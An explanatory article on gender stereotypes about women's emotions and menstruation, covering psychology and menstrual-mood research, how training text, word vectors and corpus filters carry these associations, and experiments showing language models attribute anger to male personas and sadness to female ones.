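# Stereotypes about women's emotions and biology in language models

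## Stereotypes about women, emotion and menstruation, and how a language model learns them

A language model is a program trained to predict the next piece of text, and it learns patterns from the writing it trains on. Much of that writing describes women as emotional, and some of it attributes their feelings to hormones or menstruation. Researchers have tested whether models repeat these stereotypes when they guess a person's feelings, play a character or write about a patient. In these experiments, a stereotype is a generalisation about a social group that someone applies to its members whether or not it is true of them.

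In a real survey of emotional experiences, a woman reported feeling anger "When I had a serious argument with a dear person." For *Angry Men, Sad Women*, Plaza-del-Arco, Cercas Curry and colleagues (2024) gave this sentence to Llama-2-7b, a small model from Meta, and asked which emotion it would mainly feel in that situation. When they told the model it was a woman, its answer was sadness, with the explanation that the argument might have damaged the relationship. When they told it that it was a man, its answer was anger, and the explanation cited a natural instinct to defend himself.

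### What people believe about women's and men's emotions

The model's two answers match a belief that most people share. *Leading with their hearts?* (Brescoll, 2016), a review of research on how ideas about emotion affect women in leadership, cites a Gallup poll from 2000 in which over 90% of respondents said that women were more emotional than men. Plant and colleagues (2000) found that people think women express every emotion, including sadness and fear, more than men do, except anger and pride. People see anger as more typical of men.

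This belief is also very strong. Psychologists often measure a difference by dividing the gap between two average ratings by the spread of the ratings (the standard deviation), and by convention they call 0.8 large. Brescoll calculated 2.74 for the belief that women show more sadness than men, compared with only 0.20 for the belief that men are more aggressive than women.

People read the stereotype into behaviour even when there is no difference. In *Sex Differences: A Study of the Eye of the Beholder* (1976), Condry and Condry showed adults the same film of an infant, telling some that it was a boy and others that it was a girl. When the baby reacted to a jack-in-the-box, viewers who thought it was a boy tended to see anger, and viewers who thought it was a girl tended to see fear.

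Brescoll separates feeling an emotion from showing it. Most people think that women and men feel much the same but that women show more. Brescoll considers this partly right, since women and men report similar levels of guilt, shame and pride, while observers see women express more. But the stereotype may influence what observers see. *She's Emotional. He's Having a Bad Day* (Barrett and Bliss-Moreau, 2009) reviews studies that replaced observers with electrodes that record facial muscle movement. Some found a sex difference and some did not. The stereotype may also affect self-reports. Women describe themselves as the more expressive sex when they answer in general terms, but women's and men's reports of their immediate reactions to specific events do not differ in the same way.

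Barrett and Bliss-Moreau suspected that the belief survives because people explain women's and men's emotions differently. For example, an onlooker might conclude that a crying woman is an emotional person but wonder what happened to a crying man. To test this, they showed 48 Boston College students 32 faces, half of them women's, with moderate expressions of anger, fear, sadness or disgust. Each face had a sentence under it that explained the expression, such as "Got yelled at by the boss". They rotated the sentences so that, across the students, each one appeared with both men's and women's faces. The students then saw the faces again without the sentences and had to decide quickly whether each person was "emotional" or "having a bad day".

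For each of the four emotions, each student judged women's faces eight times and men's faces eight times. On average, students chose "emotional" 4.07 times for women and 3.46 times for men, or about 51% and 43% of the time. This was true of both male and female students. Forgetting does not explain the gap, because students recalled the sentences at least as well when they had seen them with women's faces. They also did not remember the women's expressions as more intense than they were. Disgust was the only emotion for which students explained men's and women's faces in the same way.

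A second experiment, with 46 students, added faces blended from a man's and a woman's and gave them masculine or feminine hairstyles. The "male" blends looked more feminine than real men, so Barrett and Bliss-Moreau sorted all the faces by how feminine other people rated them. The students chose "emotional" for 52% of feminine-looking faces and 45% of masculine-looking ones, a result that is about looks as much as sex. Both experiments found a gap of seven or eight percentage points in snap judgements by fewer than a hundred students, who had only two answers to choose from, so they are modest evidence for a claim about people in general.

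Studies with other designs do show a similar pattern. Barrett and Bliss-Moreau describe a study by Shields and Crowley in which people read about someone whose car had been stolen, and explained a man's distress by the theft and a woman's by her character. They also describe work by Brescoll and Uhlmann in which people watched job interviews and saw an angry woman as an angrier person than an angry man. Stating an outside reason for the anger removed that difference. It did not do so for the faces, where every expression came with a reason, perhaps because people use such information only when they have time to think.

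In one of Brescoll's own experiments, participants read about a leader who made a decision, with no mention of the leader's feelings. They inferred that emotion had driven the decision when the leader was a woman, but not when a man made the same decision. They also thought the woman's decision was worse and were less willing to hire her.

### Menstruation as a reason to discount a woman's feelings

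When people think a woman's emotions come from inside her, they can easily attribute them to her menstrual cycle. Sánchez-López and colleagues at INGENIO, a research institute in Valencia, studied menstrual stigma among more than 4,000 participants in Spain for *Mapping the Social Impact of Menstrual Stigma in Spain* (2026). Many participants described how others had used menstruation to question or discredit their emotions, their decisions or their part in a conflict, mostly at home or in close relationships, according to *Menstruation continues to shape participation in everyday life* (2026), published by UPV, the university that runs INGENIO jointly with Spain's national research council. UPV doesn't give the number of these accounts, so they show that people do this but not how often.

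About 41% of the same participants had at some time missed work because of pain, nausea or vomiting, and others went to work despite severe pain because they feared losing their jobs or seeming less committed. Pain was the main reason participants gave for changing their routines, according to CSIC's *La menstruación condiciona la vida cotidiana de más del 80%* (2026), the research council's own account. People may dismiss a woman's anger as menstrual and also refuse to take her menstrual pain seriously. A language model could therefore fail her either by blaming her cycle for her opinions or by playing down her symptoms to avoid a stereotype.

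*Mood and the Menstrual Cycle* (Romans, Clarkson and colleagues, 2012) cites two studies in which people rated women they believed to be menstruating as less competent and less likeable than other women, and as more irritable, sad and angry. Scientists acted on a version of this idea when, for decades, they left women and female animals out of research, partly because they assumed that changing hormone levels would make the data too variable. *Little evidence for sex or ovarian hormone influences on affective variability* (Weigard, Loviska and Beltz, 2021) describes this history before testing the assumption.

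### What daily records show about mood and the cycle

The medical idea that women's mood drops before a period dates to 1931, when the gynaecologist Robert Frank and the psychoanalyst Karen Horney proposed it. It is difficult to test because women's expectations affect what they report. Romans and colleagues describe two experiments in which researchers misled women about where they were in their cycle. Women who believed they were premenstrual reported significantly more symptoms than women who did not. In a 1978 study of 46 students, negative mood followed the cycle when the students knew the study's purpose, but not when the researchers hid it.

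In the better studies, women therefore rate their mood every day. Romans and colleagues collected 47 studies that did this for at least one full cycle, among women who had not sought help for mood problems. Eighteen found no link between low mood and any phase of the cycle. Another eighteen found low mood both before the period and in some other phase, most often during bleeding. Only seven found the classic pattern, with low mood confined to the days before the period, and four found low mood only at other times.

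The review does not show that premenstrual syndrome (PMS) is a myth, though readers have taken it that way. The commentary *If PMS is a myth, then what on earth can we blame* objects that Romans and colleagues never denied that PMS exists or that hormones affect mood. In their own count, 25 of the 47 studies found low mood in a stretch of the cycle that included the premenstrual days. The review does undermine the idea that a distinct premenstrual slump is normal for women, but even that conclusion rests on uneven evidence. The samples ranged from 6 to 900 women, more than half of the studies followed only one cycle, and more than half told the women what the research was about. Counting studies also doesn't show how far mood fell in those that found a drop.

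Weigard and colleagues tested whether women's moods vary more than men's. They had 142 people rate their positive and negative feelings every evening for 75 days: 30 men, 28 women with natural cycles and 84 women on contraceptive pills, which even out hormone levels. The groups looked similar in how widely their moods ranged and in how far one day's mood carried over to the next. For the comparison of men with naturally cycling women, the data were between 2.1 and 3.7 times as likely if there was no difference as if there was one. By the usual conventions, that is weak to moderate evidence against the idea that women are more changeable than men, and the groups were small. The study also looked only for repeating patterns of up to seven days, so it could detect a weekly rhythm in mood but not a monthly one.

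Researchers agree fairly well on timing. A cycle lasts about 28 days, counted from the first day of bleeding. Ovulation occurs near the middle, and the luteal phase runs from ovulation to the next period. *Good sleep is a mood buffer for young women during menses* summarises research showing that, where daily records show a change, mood is usually worst in the three days before bleeding and during bleeding, when oestrogen and progesterone are low. But the pattern varies between women. Kiesner, Eisenlohr-Moul and Vidotto (2022), in *Affective Risk Associated With Menstrual Cycle Symptom Change*, followed 376 female students in two groups and found that symptoms rose around menstruation in some and in mid-cycle in others. Among women who already have depression, the decline may start much earlier. Delray, Lewis and Hayes (2025), in *Tracking mood symptoms across the menstrual cycle in women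 with depression*, analysed app records from 352 such women and found that mood declined gradually from 14 days before the period.

A small minority of women have a disabling condition called premenstrual dysphoric disorder (PMDD). *Unveiling the burden of premenstrual dysphoric disorder* lists depressed mood, anxiety and physical complaints among its symptoms, which typically appear late in the luteal phase and clear in the week after the period. Prevalence estimates depend on the method. In *The prevalence of premenstrual dysphoric disorder*, Reilly, Patel and colleagues (2024) pooled the available studies and found a prevalence of 7.7% for provisional diagnoses, which were made without tracking symptoms as they occurred. The prevalence was 3.2% when daily tracking had confirmed the diagnosis, and 1.6% for confirmed diagnoses in samples from the general community.

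Milder symptoms are far more common, though the figure depends almost entirely on the definition. In a Swiss survey cited in *Premenstrual Syndrome and Nutritional Factors*, 91% of women reported at least one premenstrual symptom, which might be physical, but only 10.3% met the criteria for PMS and 3.1% met those for PMDD. Writers can find a figure to support the claim that nearly all women suffer before their periods or that hardly any do, and both claims appear in the text language models learn from.

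### How text prediction turns an association into an answer

During training, a program gives the model a stretch of text, and the model assigns a probability to every token (a word or part of a word) that could come next. The program then computes a penalty, which is minus the natural logarithm of the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next. A probability of 0.5 gives a penalty of 0.69, and a probability of 0.1 gives a penalty of 2.30. The program then adjusts the model's internal numbers slightly to lower the penalty, and it repeats this process over billions of sentences.

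Suppose the words "she slammed the door because she was" occur a hundred times in the training text, followed sixty times by "upset" and forty times by "angry". The model's average penalty is lowest when it gives "upset" a probability of 0.6 and "angry" 0.4. The penalty doesn't depend on whether the women in those sentences were in fact upset. Real models rarely see the same words a hundred times and have to generalise from similar sentences, so a pattern found in many descriptions of women can affect how a model completes a sentence that no one has written before. Hafner (2025), in *Do language models have an issue with gender?*, makes the same point about sentences that begin with "women are", where the model learns that a sexist continuation is likely because the training data contain many of them, alongside feminist blogs and health websites. Hafner calls this part of the core mechanism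 by which models learn to write, not a bug.

The rule an operator chooses for turning a model's probabilities into words can further exaggerate a skew in the training text. Under a common setting, temperature zero, the model always picks the most probable word. If it gives "upset" a probability of 0.6, reflecting a 60–40 split in the text, it will write "upset" every time. Plaza-del-Arco and colleagues used this setting, as researchers often do, because it makes results repeatable. The share of "sadness" answers can therefore be much larger than the probability the model gives that word.

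A model that has had only this training is a base model. It continues whatever text it is given, so it may well follow a question with more questions. To make a chat model, developers train the base model further to answer users helpfully and safely, typically with sample answers that people have written or rated. Early models answered the question "What is a woman?" with a range of misogynistic stereotypes, Hafner writes, and modern ones refuse to answer it. Hafner argues that the older associations remain inside the model and that the extra training mostly keeps them from surfacing. Hafner and two colleagues tested 16 models, including versions of GPT-2, Llama and Mistral, and found that they still tied gender closely to the sexed body. Those models are now old, and developers' methods have changed since. But the model that associated the woman with sadness and the man with anger was a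 chat model, so the further training had not removed that association.

People who use or test a chat model can steer it without retraining it. A system prompt is a set of instructions, placed before the conversation, that tells the model what role to take or how to behave. A persona is an identity the model is told to adopt, such as "a woman", either in the system prompt or in an ordinary message. The wording of that instruction matters, and Plaza-del-Arco and colleagues used three versions. One told the model that it was critical to stay true to the "characteristics and attributes" of the role. This comes close to asking for a portrait of the group, but it didn't say what women's characteristics are, so the model did more than obey when it supplied them.

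To isolate the effect of gender, researchers use a gender swap test, in which they give the model two inputs that differ only in the person's gender or sex and compare the outputs. Condry and Condry similarly changed only what viewers believed about the baby's sex. At temperatures above zero, a model may give different answers to the same input, so a tester who counts every changed answer as an effect of gender will mistake chance variation for bias.

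### True differences, exaggerated ones and false ones

A gender swap test can show that a model treats women and men differently. Whether the model is wrong to do so depends on the facts about women and men, and the evidence about people is consistent with several answers.

A model that raises PMDD as a possibility for a thirty-year-old woman with recurring low mood, but not for a man, is reproducing a real biological difference. A model can also exaggerate a real difference. If it gave disabling premenstrual symptoms to every third woman in its stories, it would overstate the confirmed rate of PMDD ten to twenty times, but each story would be plausible on its own, so the exaggeration would show up only in a count of many stories. Other differences that a model might reproduce have little or no basis. Weigard and colleagues found no support in their records for the idea that women's moods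 swing more widely from day to day than men's. The belief that a woman's anger comes from her temperament and a man's from his circumstances is also poorly supported, since people held it even when the circumstances were the same.

Even an accurate average is a poor guide to what one person feels. If women really did report sadness after arguments more often than men, the model's answer would still have been wrong about the woman in the survey, who was angry. Researchers could check that answer against a record of what she felt. No such record exists when a model writes about an invented patient or plays a fictional character, so researchers have to compare its output with how often a feeling or symptom occurs among real women and men.

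## What training text says about women's feelings and bodies

A language model picks up its associations from its training text, but outsiders can rarely inspect that text. Stranisci and Hardmeier (2025), in *What Are They Filtering Out?*, read 55 technical reports on language models and found that developers have become less open about how they select and filter training text. Researchers therefore study corpora, which are large collections of text, made up of books, news articles and web pages like the ones models learn from.

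### The adjectives writers use for women

The simplest way to study a corpus is to count how writers describe women and men. In *Unsupervised Discovery of Gendered Language through Latent-Variable Modeling*, Hoyle, Wolf-Sonkin and colleagues (2019) used 3.5 million digitised books containing 11 billion words. A program had already marked the grammar of each sentence, so they could pick out adjectives that describe a woman and ignore those that merely appear near the word for her. They compared 23 pairs of words, such as "woman" and "man" or "waitress" and "waiter", and collected about 37 million noun-adjective combinations.

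The books mention men about twice as often as women, so raw counts would make most adjectives look masculine. Hoyle and colleagues instead scored each adjective by how far its frequency for one gender departs from its usual frequency. In the simplest version of their method, this gives the same ranking as pointwise mutual information (PMI), a standard measure of how strongly two things go together:

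PMI(adjective, gender) = ln [ P(adjective | gender) / P(adjective) ]

P(adjective | gender) is the adjective's share of all adjectives describing that gender, and P(adjective) is its share of all adjectives in the data. If "tearful" made up 5 in every 100,000 adjectives about women but only 2 in every 100,000 overall, its score for women would be ln(5/2), or about 0.92. A score of zero would mean that the two shares were equal. The full method also estimates whether writers use each adjective in a positive, negative or neutral way.

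Hoyle and colleagues then sorted the 200 highest-scoring adjectives of each kind by meaning. The adjectives for women were more often about the body and about feelings. "Hysterical", "sullen", "unhappy" and "discontented" were among the top 25 negative adjectives for women, and "rational" was among the top 25 positive adjectives for men. The negative verbs most typical of women included "weep", "scream" and "worry", and those for men included "murder", "fight" and "kill". But writers did not describe women more negatively overall. The only significant difference in sentiment was that adjectives for men were more often neutral.

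The scores also agreed fairly well with a 1970s survey in which psychologists asked people which of 63 adjectives were typical of women or men (the correlation was 0.59, where 1 would be perfect agreement). Some of the mismatch arises because writers mention what they find unusual. In these books, for example, writers call only men "effeminate", although people rate it as a very feminine word. Some differences between the words used for women and men have nothing to do with prejudice, such as the use of "pregnant" almost entirely for women. Hoyle and colleagues combined books from all years, so their lists can't show whether writers still call women hysterical or mostly did so long ago.

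### How word vectors measure an association

Word vectors capture some of the associations across a sentence or a page that counting adjectives misses. A word vector is a list of numbers, often several hundred, that represents a word. A program computes it from nearby words in a corpus, so words used in similar contexts get similar vectors. For example, the vector for "France" is close to that for "Austria", as Garg, Schiebinger and colleagues (2017) note in *Word Embeddings Quantify 100 Years of Gender and Ethnic Stereotypes*.

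Researchers usually compare two vectors, u and v, by their cosine similarity, which depends on the angle between them and not on their lengths:

cos(u, v) = (u · v) / (|u| |v|)

To find u · v, multiply the first number in u by the first number in v, the second by the second and so on, then add the results. |u|, the length of u, is the square root of the sum of its squared numbers. For u = (3, 4) and v = (4, 3), the cosine is (12 + 12) / (5 × 5) = 0.96, so the vectors point in almost the same direction. A cosine of 1 means exactly the same direction, 0 means a right angle and −1 means opposite directions.

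In 2017 Caliskan, Bryson and Narayanan used cosines to build the Word Embedding Association Test, or WEAT ("embedding" is another name for a word vector). *The Geometry of Distributed Representations* (2020) gives its formula. The tester chooses two sets of target words, X and Y, such as words for women and words for men, and two sets of attribute words, A and B, such as family words and career words. For each target word w, the tester calculates:

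s(w, A, B) = mean of cos(w, a) over the words a in A − mean of cos(w, b) over the words b in B

A positive value means that w is closer to the words in A. The tester then compares the two sets of target words by calculating an effect size:

d = (mean of s over X − mean of s over Y) / standard deviation of s over X and Y together

In this example with invented numbers, X contains "woman" and "she", Y contains "man" and "he", A contains "emotional" and "tearful", and B contains "rational" and "logical". Suppose the cosine of "woman" is 0.40 with "emotional" and 0.36 with "tearful", for a mean of 0.38. Suppose it is 0.20 with "rational" and 0.16 with "logical", for a mean of 0.18. Then s for "woman" is 0.38 − 0.18 = 0.20. The table shows the same calculation for all four words.

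| Target word | Mean cosine with emotion words | Mean cosine with reason words | s |
|---|---|---|---|
| woman | 0.38 | 0.18 | 0.20 |
| she | 0.32 | 0.20 | 0.12 |
| man | 0.24 | 0.28 | −0.04 |
| he | 0.26 | 0.22 | 0.04 |

The mean of s is 0.16 for the female words and 0 for the male words. The standard deviation of the four values is 0.0894, so d = 0.16 / 0.0894 = 1.79. WEAT divides by the spread of all the words together, not the spread within each group, so d can't exceed 2 and the usual threshold of 0.8 for a large difference doesn't apply. A high d is also possible when a male word is associated with emotion. In this example, "he" is slightly closer to the emotion words than to the reason words.

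To see whether chance could produce the result, the tester reshuffles the target words between X and Y and recalculates the difference each time. Four words can be divided into an X pair and a Y pair in six ways, and only the original division gives a difference as large as 0.16. The probability of getting it by chance is therefore 1 in 6, or 0.17, well above the usual 0.05 limit for statistical significance. With eight words in each set there would be 12,870 divisions, so a real difference would be much easier to tell from chance.

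Even a significant WEAT result may mislead. *A Multilingual Perspective on Probing Gender Bias* (2024) cites a proof by Ethayarajh and colleagues that WEAT systematically overestimates bias, and *The BIAS Detection Framework* (2024) warns that the effect size may be an artefact of how the vectors are distributed. Word vectors also don't capture what a sentence claims. "It is a myth that women are emotional" puts "women" near "emotional" just as an insult does, so an article rejecting the stereotype can strengthen the association.

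### Women and emotion words in word vectors

Garg and colleagues used word vectors to track the stereotype through the twentieth century. They used a separate set of vectors for each decade, which other researchers had computed from Google Books and the Corpus of Historical American English. They averaged the vectors for words such as "she" and "her", did the same for "he" and "him", and measured how much closer each adjective was to the female average than to the male one.

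"Hysterical" was one of the five adjectives most closely linked to women in the 1920 vectors, but by 1990 it was no longer in the top hundred. "Emotional" was not in the top ten for 1910 or 1950, although "sentimental" and "passionate" were in the top ten for 1910. By 1990 "emotional" was in the top ten, along with "maternal", "caring" and "soft". Over the same century, words for intelligence became more closely linked to women, especially after the 1960s, while words for physical appearance showed no clear trend.

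The fall of "hysterical" fits the word's history, since doctors used it as a catch-all diagnosis for women until the mid-1900s. But Garg and colleagues warn that the rank of any single word is unreliable. In a different set of vectors, computed from Google News, "hysterical" was more strongly linked to women than "emotional" was. Their broad finding, that writers' descriptions of women changed sharply around the 1960s and 1970s, is more reliable because it uses many adjectives.

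Garg and colleagues also checked whether the vectors reflect facts or beliefs. They compared the Google News vectors for jobs with the share of women in each occupation and with people's ratings of how stereotypically female it was. Both matched the vectors, but in a statistical model that included both, only the ratings still predicted the vectors. The text therefore followed the stereotype more closely than it followed the workforce. No one can repeat this check for emotions, because no census records what women and men feel.

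*Biased Embeddings from Wild Data* (2018) compared women's and men's names with large sets of positive and negative emotion words and found no clear difference. Hoyle and colleagues also found no overall sentiment gap in the books they studied. These results don't contradict the stereotype that women are more emotional. If writers link women to feelings of every kind, women's names will be closer to both sets of words, and the link won't show up when positive words are compared with negative ones.

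In *The Content of Gender Stereotypes Embedded in Language Use* (2021), Goodhew, Reynolds and colleagues measured how close the 100 most common American names for girls and for boys in the 1960s were to 24 trait words, using word vectors built from novels, newspapers and other general reading. In earlier research, people had said which of these traits women and men should or should not have. Female names were closer to six traits considered undesirable in men, including "emotional", "moody" and "shy", than to six considered desirable in men, such as "assertive" and "decisive". This gap was larger for more common female names. Common male names were closer to the desirable traits.

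This is weak evidence, because most of the comparisons showed no systematic bias, as Goodhew and colleagues acknowledge, and the pattern that led them to look more closely at female names narrowly missed statistical significance (p = 0.09). The individual similarities were also tiny, such as 0.08 between "assertive" and "Michael" and 0.05 between "assertive" and "Lisa". And the result combines six undesirable traits, so "shy" or "yielding" could account for it even if "emotional" contributed nothing.

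Books and newspapers leave out most of what people say to each other. Charlesworth, Yang and colleagues (2021) looked for gender stereotypes in word vectors from everyday conversation as well as formal writing. They found such stereotypes across formats, age groups and periods, according to a summary published by the Society for Personality and Social Psychology. So gender stereotypes in general are not limited to old books, but the evidence about emotion comes mainly from the adjectives Hoyle and colleagues studied, with some support from Garg and colleagues.

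### Menstruation and hormones in text

There is much less evidence that people blame women's moods on menstruation or hormones in ordinary text. None of the 75 adjectives in Hoyle and colleagues' top lists for women refers to either, although "fertile" is among them. No published study appears to have measured this pattern in a large general corpus, but many people who write about language models assume it exists.

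The closest evidence comes from magazines. *The media construct a menstrual monster* (1990) analysed 78 articles about premenstrual syndrome from 1980 to 1987 and found a strong bias towards reporting negative changes over the menstrual cycle. The articles also gave a confusing range of symptoms and contradictory advice about treatment. But articles about a syndrome would be expected to discuss symptoms, and they can't show how often writers mention a woman's cycle when writing about something else, such as an argument or a decision at work.

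Work on menopause is more recent. Rowson (2023), in *Hot topic*, examined 2,993 British press articles and found growing attention to menopause, which the study analysed as a source of stigma. Vargas-Sierra (2024), in *Framing menopause from negative emotional language*, used a corpus to study metaphors for menopause in medical writing. However, stereotypes about menopausal women may not apply to younger women.

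Medical text may also put too much weight on mood. In her work on diagnosing premenstrual syndrome, King argues that mood symptoms are neither the most common nor the most disruptive premenstrual changes, and that doctors focus on them partly because of the old myth that women's biology makes them irrational. Ito, in *What six decades of medical research tell us about social movements?*, used word vectors to trace which terms researchers associate with "menstruation" in 85,777 medical abstracts. This method can show how researchers' interests have shifted, but abstracts show little about how people talk about a colleague or a girlfriend.

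Merriam-Webster's *Words to Describe premenstrual* lists nouns that often follow the adjective. Most are physical or clinical, such as "bloating", "headaches" and "endometrium", and a few concern feelings, such as "irritability", "blues" and "emotionality". The list doesn't include frequencies, so it doesn't show how often the word is used about mood.

Word vectors would not settle whether training text stereotypes women as hormonal. "Menstruation" and "pregnant" should both be close to "woman" because of biology, and the vector for "hormonal" mixes hormonal contraception with remarks that a woman is "just hormonal". A search for "menstruation" also misses euphemisms such as "that time of the month". In a bachelor's thesis, *Menstrual X-phemisms in the Corpus of Contemporary American English (COCA)*, Hanikat (2025) set out to find which euphemisms and blunt expressions Americans use and in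 what contexts. To measure the stereotype, researchers would have to collect passages in which a writer explains someone's mood, and count how often the explanation is hormonal for women and for men.

### How filters change the text

Before training a model, developers remove spam, broken pages and material they consider offensive from the text they collect, and this can change what the model learns about women's bodies. The best-documented case is C4, a corpus made from an April 2019 copy of much of the public web and used to train models such as T5. One of its filters deleted every page that contained any word on a blocklist.

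The stock photo company Shutterstock maintains that list. According to *Our List of Dirty, Naughty, Obscene, and Otherwise Bad Words*, the company uses it to filter search suggestions and recommendations, and asks of each word, "What wouldn't we want to suggest that people look at?" Shutterstock did not design the list for choosing training text, and a photo site may reasonably decline to suggest a word that belongs in any medical textbook.

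Dodge, Sap and colleagues (2021), in *Documenting Large Webtext Corpora*, compared versions of C4 with and without this filter. The filter removed about 8% of the pages, reducing the corpus from 395 million to 365 million, but 21% of the text, measured in tokens. The deleted pages were therefore over three times as long, on average, as the ones that remained. This is to be expected when a single word can get a whole page deleted, since a long page has more chances to contain one.

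Dodge and colleagues randomly sampled 100,000 deleted pages and used a program to group them into 50 clusters by vocabulary. Only 16 clusters, with 31% of the pages, were largely sexual. Others contained pages on science, medicine and health, or on law and politics. The remaining 69% of pages were not all harmless, since a cluster is only a rough guide to the pages in it. But the blocklist includes the word "sex", so it would delete an article about sex hormones or sex differences in depression.

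Dodge and colleagues did not count pages on women's health separately, so the size of that loss is unknown. A similar list, in the *sensitive_words* package on docs.rs, a site for programmers, includes "vagina", "vulva" and "clitoris" but not "penis" or any word for menstruation. A filter using this list would delete a clinic's page about vaginal pain if the page used the word "vagina", but keep a joke about a woman's "time of the month". Such filters could remove accurate information about women's bodies while leaving the stereotypes in place, though no one has shown that they do so on a large scale.

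*The RefinedWeb Dataset for Falcon LLM* (2023) describes a corpus whose developers blocked adult pages by web address, partly because word lists had removed too much legal and medical text.

Filters also affect how much a corpus contains about women. Stranisci and Hardmeier applied seven filters to samples of web pages from 2024 and counted the mentions of real, named people that each removed. Shutterstock's word list removed 4.2% of the mentions of Western women and 2.3% of those of Western men. Much of what it caught was sexual, and across the word lists and toxicity classifiers they tested, the occupation removed most often for Western women was pornographic actor. Stranisci and Hardmeier acknowledge that some of this loss may be welcome.

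Filters that keep only pages resembling a trusted source had the opposite effect. The strictest removed 44.6% of the mentions of Western men and 33.1% of those of Western women. It also kept 69.3% of the sentences that other filters had flagged as harmful, so well-written text can still contain insults. All these figures concern famous people with entries in a public database, and don't directly measure how writers describe an ordinary woman's feelings.

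### From the text to a model's answers

An association in a corpus doesn't show how a chat model will respond, because the model processes whole sentences and its developers have trained it further to answer in particular ways. To connect the association to the model's responses, researchers have to measure both the text and a model trained on it.

Dodge and colleagues compared a model's ethnic bias with the text it was trained on. They gave UnifiedQA, a question-answering model built on T5, 294,000 questions that each made it choose between people of two ethnicities. One question described an Arab woman and a Jewish woman taking classes together and asked which was a bad driver. The model tended to favour "Jewish" and disfavour "Arab". In C4, the web text used to train T5, 73.2% of the positive or negative words in the same paragraph as "Jewish" were positive, compared with 65.7% for "Arab".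 The gap was smaller in articles from the *New York Times* and absent in those from Al Jazeera, so a developer's choice of websites affects which associations a corpus contains.

The model's bias matched the text, but Dodge and colleagues say they did not show that one caused the other. They looked closely at only two ethnicities, and other features of the text or the later training could have produced the same answers. A stronger test would train two otherwise identical models, one on the full text and one on text without the suspect passages, and ask both the same questions. To test the link between women's moods and menstruation this way, researchers would first have to find the passages that make it. Stranisci and Hardmeier leave the effect of their filters on models to future work.

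## Emotions that models attribute when told to be a woman or a man

The answers about the argument with a dear person were part of a much larger experiment by Plaza-del-Arco and colleagues. It used 7,586 events from the International Survey on Emotion Antecedents and Reactions (ISEAR), in which about 3,000 people in 37 countries described times when they had felt anger, disgust, fear, guilt, joy, sadness or shame. The researchers asked five models to name the main emotion for each event, once as a woman and once as a man under each of three persona instructions, which produced 227,580 answers.

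The answers date from January and February 2024 and come from three sizes of Meta's Llama 2, Mistral-7b and GPT-4. Developers have since replaced all of these models, so the results are mainly useful as a baseline for newer ones.

### Anger for men and sadness for women

The models gave 113,790 answers as each gender. They answered "anger" 13,173 times (about 12%) when told to be a man and 7,042 times (about 6%) when told to be a woman. They answered "sadness" more often as women (10,635 times) than as men (6,886). They also attributed more pride (3,275 against 1,392) and frustration (9,419 against 5,990) as men, and more joy (6,520 against 4,415) and fear (12,589 against 10,604) as women. This is close to the stereotype that Plant and colleagues found in people.

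The table shows the counts for each model. The number in a Llama or Mistral name is the model's size in billions of parameters, the internal numbers that training adjusts.

| Model | Anger, as a man | Anger, as a woman | Sadness, as a man | Sadness, as a woman |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama2-7b | 2,812 | 2,034 | 769 | 972 |
| Llama2-13b | 2,375 | 877 | 684 | 1,562 |
| Llama2-70b | 3,270 | 645 | 1,265 | 2,987 |
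| Mistral-7b | 3,109 | 2,608 | 2,618 | 3,425 |
| GPT-4 | 1,607 | 878 | 1,550 | 1,689 |

All five models attributed anger more often to men and sadness more often to women. Llama2-70b attributed anger to men about five times as often as to women, and the gap widened with model size in the Llama 2 family. GPT-4 attributed anger to men almost twice as often, but sadness to women only 9% more often. The models did not agree on every emotion. For example, Llama2-7b attributed shame more often to women, while Llama2-70b attributed it more often to men.

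Plaza-del-Arco and colleagues dropped answers of more than one word, about 6% of the total, and some of these were refusals. If the models refused more often when told to be a woman, the women's totals would be slightly too low, but that would not explain why the models attributed sadness to women more often.

The models answered for both personas on every event, so the answers can be compared. When the models attributed anger to the man, they also attributed it to the woman in 53% of cases. In the rest, they often gave her sadness, fear, hurt or betrayal. If this comparison matched the answers one to one, the 53% comes to about 7,000 answers, nearly all the anger attributed to women. The models would then almost never have attributed anger to a woman for an event without also attributing it to a man. When the models attributed sadness to women, the other emotions they gave men included anger,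 disappointment and frustration.

Plaza-del-Arco and colleagues argue that this shift takes away women's agency, because an angry person wants to do something about a wrong while a sad person feels helpless. Their argument fits sadness and fear better than betrayal, which, like anger, implies that someone else is to blame.

After cleaning, the answers contained 471 different words. "Hysteria", "helpless" and "nurturing" appeared only for women, and "authority", "bravery" and "stoicism" only for men. These words are weaker evidence than the counts because Plaza-del-Arco and colleagues chose 20 examples for each gender that might be linked to stereotypes, and they don't say how often each one appeared. "Hysteria" was not among the 25 most common answers.

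### Comparing the answers with what people had felt

The gap could reflect a real difference between women and men. To test this, Plaza-del-Arco and colleagues limited the model to the seven emotions in the survey and compared its answers with the emotion each respondent had reported. They published the results for one model, Llama2-13b.

For anger, recall is the share of reported anger events for which the model answers "anger", and precision is the share of its "anger" answers that are correct. Recall was 0.93 when the model answered as a man and 0.49 when it answered as a woman, so as a woman it missed about half of the events that had made someone angry. Precision was 0.51 as a man and 0.81 as a woman. For every 100 real anger events, the model therefore answered "anger" about 182 times as a man, and 89 of those answers were wrong. As a woman it answered "anger" only about 60 times.

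When told to be a woman, the model answered "sadness" more than twice as often as respondents had reported it (recall 0.98, precision 0.46). When told to be a man, it gave that answer about as often as respondents had (recall 0.88, precision 0.85). Gender made almost no difference to recall for joy, the only positive emotion of the seven, which was 1.00 for men and 0.99 for women.

ISEAR asked respondents for an example of each of seven emotions, so it contains almost the same number of events for each. An accurate model would therefore answer "anger" about equally often for women and men. The survey doesn't measure how often women and men get angry in daily life, so the model may have relied on a real difference that the survey evened out. But that difference would have to be very large to justify missing half of women's anger, and the self-reports that Barrett and Bliss-Moreau reviewed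 give little reason to expect one.

Plaza-del-Arco and colleagues also did not ask the same questions without a persona, so it is unclear whether "man" or "woman" moved the answers further from the model's default. Another weakness is that Llama2-13b had one of the widest gaps between women and men. The researchers report that the other models followed the same patterns, but Mistral-7b probably made smaller errors, since its anger counts for women and men were much closer.

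*From Anger to Joy* (Kamruzzaman, Al Monsur et al., 2025) used the same survey to test GPT-4o-mini, Gemma2-9B, Llama3.2-3B and a version of Mistral-7B. The study first gave the models only a nationality, then added a gender. Like the previous generation, these small models attributed more anger to male personas and more sadness to female personas. They also attributed more shame to male personas and more fear to female personas, while joy was similar for both.

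The comparison with real respondents is less convincing. In 15 of 16 countries, adding "male" raised the models' accuracy on anger by exactly 0.05, and in 14 of them adding "female" lowered it by exactly 0.01. Different people answered in each country, so the changes should have varied much more. Even if the figures are right, better accuracy on men's anger would not show that the stereotype is true, because a model that answers "anger" more often will find more real cases but also produce more false ones, as Llama2-13b did.

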